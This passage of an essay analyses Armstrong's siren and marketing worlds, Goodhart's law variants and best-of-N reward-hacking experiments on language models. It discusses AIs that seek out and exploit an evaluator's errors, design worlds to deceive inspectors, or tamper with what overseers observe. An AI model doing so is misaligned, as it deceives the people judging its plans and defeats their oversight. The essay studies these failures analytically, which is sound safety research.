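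On this view, a better evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because the AI is still looking for the evaluator's mistakes. Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He also applied the argument to some forms of indirect normativity, including an AI that looks for the plan a simulated CEV process would rate highest. He didn't object to rewarding an AI during training, since a reward can shape what an AI cares about without the AI coming to care about the reward itself. He also didn't object to ordinary planning, in which someone thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best.

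One commenter agreed that an AI might trick its evaluator but asked what the alternative was. Designers who try to give an AI a direct goal can also get it slightly wrong. For example, a mother might end up with a child who loves difficulty and takes ever harder courses while getting worse grades. Trainers who mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, and reward the AI for it, may teach it to make pictures. The commenter thought the size of these errors in practice determines which approach is safer.

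Turner replied that a direct goal doesn't have to be perfect, whereas one badly overrated plan among all possible plans can ruin a search for the highest evaluation. The commenter answered that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as this particular AI can't exploit its errors. The evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that would make the AI much smarter without improving the evaluator to match. Turner has the stronger argument about what to aim for, since an AI that isn't looking for errors is safer than one that is, other things being equal. But his description of how the hard-working child thinks is speculative, and it doesn't show that anyone can reliably train an AI to think that way.

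The commenter also argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an AI safe, because the plans aren't random and something had to generate them. This objection limits Armstrong's remedies too. A small sample of random worlds is unlikely to contain a marketing world, but three plans from a capable planner could all be attempts to win approval.

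## Goodhart's law and whether a higher score means a worse future

Searching less hard makes sense only if the top-scoring future is a worse choice than one that merely passes. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong called his problem an epistemic version of Goodhart's law. He quoted the law in its popular form, worded by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote, in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

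The usual examples of Goodhart's law involve people who react to being measured, such as teachers who teach to the test. An exhaustive search doesn't require anyone to react, because it picks out worlds that the inspectors overrate. That is probably what Armstrong meant by "epistemic". The popular wording of the law doesn't specify whether a higher score eventually becomes useless as a guide or points towards worse worlds.

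### Different peaks

One commenter in the thread thought Armstrong had shown much less than he claimed. The commenter argued that raising the threshold on the proxy, S, at first raises the average true value, V, of the worlds that pass. At a high enough threshold, S stops being a useful guide to V, and the world with the highest V may no longer pass. So the world with the highest S is probably not the one with the highest V.

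The top-scoring world isn't necessarily worse than a random world that passes a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold admits both better and worse worlds. The world with the highest S may not have the highest V, but its V need not be low. In the commenter's simple model, S and V are unrelated among the passing worlds, so the top-scoring world is worth as much, on average, as a random passing one. The commenter thought even this model was too pessimistic, because people design S to approximate V, and concluded that the top-scoring world is still the best bet.

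The objection is sound. Armstrong needs a separate reason to expect high scores to go with low value.

### Bananas and apples

He replied that raising the score uses up effort that could have gone into value. In his example, a world that grows as many bananas as it can will probably grow no apples.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose every world has 100 units of effort and spends b of them on bananas and the rest on apples. People value having both, so V = √(b × (100 − b)), but the inspectors count only bananas. If every split is equally common, the average value of a passing world changes with the threshold like this:

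| Bananas required | Average value of a passing world |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 |
| 20 | 42 |
| 60 | 37 |
| 90 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 |

A modest threshold helps a little, but a strict one does harm, and the top-scoring world is as bad as any world can be.

Another commenter explained why the relationship might reverse. Among worlds in general, how good a world seems correlates with how good it is. As a world approaches perfection, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting a human bias stays about as hard. Past some point, the easiest way to raise the score is to exploit the inspectors' errors. The commenter added that this doesn't prove the top-scoring world is a hell, and that it could still be very good.

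The original critic agreed that this happens in ordinary human situations, where people have already balanced many goals against each other. But settling for fewer bananas produces more apples only if the spare effort goes into apples. The example above assumes that all of it does. If most of it went into gravel, a random world with fewer bananas would also have few apples.

The critic conceded that a lower threshold does better when the candidates are likely futures, which already reflect people's values. But in that case the improvement comes from the pool of candidates, which contains information about V that the score lacks.

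### When the errors are normal

A world's score is S = V + E, where V is the world's value and E is the inspectors' error. If V and E are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), a world with score m has an expected value of m/2, because on average half of its score is error.

A world that scores 4 will therefore probably be worse than its score suggests, with an expected value of 2. But it is still a better choice than a world that scores 3, and it has only about a 0.2% chance of being worse than the average world. The highest-scoring of a thousand random worlds has an expected value of about 2.3, and the highest-scoring of a million about 3.4. Someone who could see V directly and chose the best world would get 3.2 and 4.9 on average.

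Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. A bidder can avoid the curse by bidding less. Inspectors who must pick one of the worlds on offer can lower their expectations, but in this model they should still pick the top-scoring one.

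### When huge errors are common

The result depends on how rare very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the same sum of value and error with other distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Large errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error always makes it rarer by the same factor, so huge errors remain fairly common.

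The table illustrates the effect by showing how many times as likely a world worth 1 is to score above a threshold as a world worth 0. The normal error has standard deviation 1, the exponential error has mean 1, and power-law errors become 5.7 times rarer with each doubling in size.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
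| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold increasingly favours the better world. With exponential errors, the better world's advantage stays constant, so raising the threshold doesn't help. With power-law errors, the advantage fades, because a world that scores 10 almost certainly scored that high because of a huge error, and one point of real value hardly affects its chances of reaching that score.

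El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when V lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the expected value of the selected options rises at first, then falls back to the average they would have without selection. By their rule of thumb, even if the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, it can be counterproductive to be more selective than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

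Armstrong can be right that choosing a world above a moderate threshold is better than choosing the top-scoring one, even when errors in the scores are independent of value. But such errors can't make the selected worlds worse, on average, than worlds drawn at random. Whatever the distribution of errors, a better world needs a smaller error in its favor to pass a given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. For the top-scoring world to be terrible, the inspectors must overrate bad worlds more than good ones.

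### When bad worlds get bigger errors

Armstrong's puppets are an example of this. The control that makes a world look perfect also takes away its inhabitants' freedom, so the most overrated worlds are bad for the same reason they are overrated.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that selecting options by score can be disastrous when the score's error depends on an option's true value. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value. The only difference is that extreme errors are more common for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the selected options falls without limit. Inspectors could therefore check that their scores were unbiased and equally precise for good and bad worlds and still miss the problem.

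Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of E and c for their covariance. If V and E are jointly normal and a is greater than b, the expected value of the options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula again gives m/2. Whenever value varies more than error, the coefficient is positive, so stricter selection yields better options. They call this the benign Goodhart's law because the correlation between score and value among the top options shrinks to zero while their value keeps rising.

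The coefficient can turn negative if errors vary more than value does. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, expected value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. But in a normal model, expected value changes with score in a straight line, so this proxy would also be misleading among ordinary worlds, where people might notice. A normal model therefore can't describe a proxy that works well for ordinary worlds and reverses only at the highest scores.

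Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when value is low. Value can't fall below 0 and averages 1 without selection. In one version, the average drops to about 1/400 among options that score above 20 and about 1/10,000 among those that score above 100. A thinner tail makes the drop steeper, because an extreme error is then stronger evidence of a low value.

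This constructed example shows what is possible, but nobody has measured how people's errors in inspecting futures would vary with the value of those futures. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses recent formal work on Goodhart's law to argue that optimising general-purpose AI needs a principled limit. The mathematics makes the danger credible, but we can't use it to set the limit without knowing how errors depend on value.

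### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that often occur together.

The effect in the normal model is called regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score on any inexact measure also selects for errors that raise the score, so the winner is usually less good than it looks.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme scores come from situations unlike those in which people learned to trust the measure. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, a rule for predicting damage from its readings could work on ordinary days and fail in a storm. Marketing worlds fit this type best. In the societies people know, someone who smiles a lot is usually happier than someone who never does, but that is little evidence that the smiling inhabitants of a world of puppets are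 happy.

In causal Goodhart, the person using a measure breaks its link with the goal by acting on the measure itself. A teacher who changes the grades on a test raises the scores without teaching the students anything. Wiring people's mouths into smiles likewise raises a measure of happiness based on smiling without making anyone happier. An exhaustive search only selects among possible worlds, but a machine that builds a world to win approval can tamper with whatever the inspectors look at.

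Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent learns which measure the regulator will use and selects options in advance, so that the regulator's choice serves the agent. An evil AI that designs a siren world does this to its inspectors. Another example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. The bounty gave people a reason to game the measure, and rewarding an AI for approval could give the AI a similar reason.

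A later commenter under Armstrong's post suggested similarly classifying the evil AI case as adversarial and the worlds that nobody built as regressional, extremal or both. Extremal is the better label for those worlds, because with a purely regressional error of the normal kind, the top-scoring world would still be the best choice.

Another commenter preferred the machine-learning term overfitting. Armstrong agreed the ideas were close, but said overfitting means fitting random noise, whereas here the AI fits the wrong target, approval instead of goodness. More data can reduce overfitting, but more data about what people approve of won't necessarily reveal what is good.

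### Armstrong's later view

By 2019 Armstrong was putting more weight on improving the goal than on limiting the search. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), he argued that giving an AI a goal differs from judging an employee by a flawed measure. The boss and the employee both roughly know what the boss wants, but it is hard to measure. With an AI, the difficulty is defining the goal, and its designers can include their own uncertainty in the definition.

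Armstrong gives the example of a robot that has to reach a flag quickly. Its designers penalise it for running over a baby, so it goes round the baby and crushes some vases they also valued. He wanted the robot to treat the baby as one instance of the things people care about. From labelled examples, it might learn that people value about one object in six, and then choose a path that avoids most unknown objects.

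People also underestimate their own uncertainty. Suppose they say they value one object in twelve, then correct this to one in nine and later to one in six, when the true figure is one in three. A robot that detects the pattern can estimate one in three without waiting for further corrections. Armstrong counted siren worlds among the ideas that should have reduced his uncertainty about human values but instead increased it, by showing how much was left to work out.

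A commenter asked how an AI would discover an error that people had ruled out completely, such as a harmful kind of computation that they had confidently valued at zero. The commenter also feared that an AI with a permanently vague goal would waste much of the universe on things people might value but don't. Armstrong was willing to accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising the wrong goal. That trade is reasonable if the vague goal includes something close to the true one, but the question about errors nobody suspects is harder to answer.

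In *When Goodharting is optimal*, published later in 2019, Armstrong argued that it is sometimes correct to pursue only the most likely goal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only bananas matter and a 40% chance that only apples do. If value rises in proportion to the amount of fruit, all 100 units of effort should go into bananas. If it rises with the square root of the amount, the best split is about 69 units for bananas and 31 for apples. Armstrong thought people fear extreme outcomes partly because their values have diminishing returns like these, so that twice as much friendship would not make up for a universe without fun.

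Armstrong concluded that "we shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects" if an AI weighs all the possible goals by their probability, puts them on a comparable scale and accounts for diminishing returns. The true goal also has to be among the candidates, without a penalty for being complicated. He thought this last condition was the hardest to ensure, and it is the one inspectors are most likely to fail. If their criteria leave out something that matters, changing the weights on those criteria won't correct the omission.

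In 2020 Armstrong wrote from the viewpoint of a well-intentioned AI that had learned to treat cancer from past operations, each scored by how few cancer cells remained. Laser surgery would score well, but so would dissolving the patient in acid. To tell them apart, the AI looks at what else usually accompanies a successful operation, such as the patient surviving, living for some years afterwards and thanking the surgeon. It pursues a higher score only while these connections hold. He thought this would be easier to calibrate than a quantilizer, because people can say which connections they care about. The approach relies on the AI meaning well, since a hostile designer could fake these signs.

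The commenter who had asked about the four types also asked Armstrong whether he now saw siren worlds as a warning against naive optimisation rather than optimisation as such. He largely agreed, but added that "some anti-optimising pressure might still be useful".

### Experiments with language models

Researchers can now test best-of-N search on a small scale. A language model writes N answers to a question, and a reward model scores them. The reward model is a second model, usually trained to predict human preferences.

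Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known early study in 2022. They optimised answers against reward models of different sizes and used a held-out reward model as a stand-in for true quality. As optimisation continued, the score being optimised kept rising, but the held-out model's score eventually fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces their main figure, which covers both best-of-N search and reinforcement learning. The held-out model could have had flaws of its own as a measure of quality.

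Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used questions with known answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote up to 512 answers to each question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the answer with the highest reward score was correct 79.3% of the time at the best number of answers, but only 71.5% of the time with 512 answers. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

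They then trained another network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They treated poor predictions as a sign that an answer was unusual and lowered that answer's score. With this correction, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1% on the maths problems and 11.0% on the harder tasks. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 80.3% and 22.1%. Including the reward score therefore roughly halved accuracy on the harder tasks, which fits the extremal explanation.

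Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that, under best-of-N search, expected true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose an answer is good only if its score falls between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. The chance of getting a good answer is then 15% with one draw, 49% with ten, about 2% with a hundred and almost 100% with a hundred thousand. So a curve that rises throughout a test might still fall later, and one that falls might rise again.

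They also provide an algorithm that finds the best N, but it needs true scores as well as proxy scores for a sample of answers. This is possible for maths answers, which someone can check, but nobody has the true score of even one complete future. The tests also involve a very limited search. Picking one answer from 512 allows 9 bits of choice, compared with 25 in Armstrong's proposal of yes-no decisions, and all the answers come from a model trained largely on human writing. Because the answers weren't designed to fool the reward model, these experiments are closer to a search that finds a marketing world by accident than to an AI that designs a siren world.
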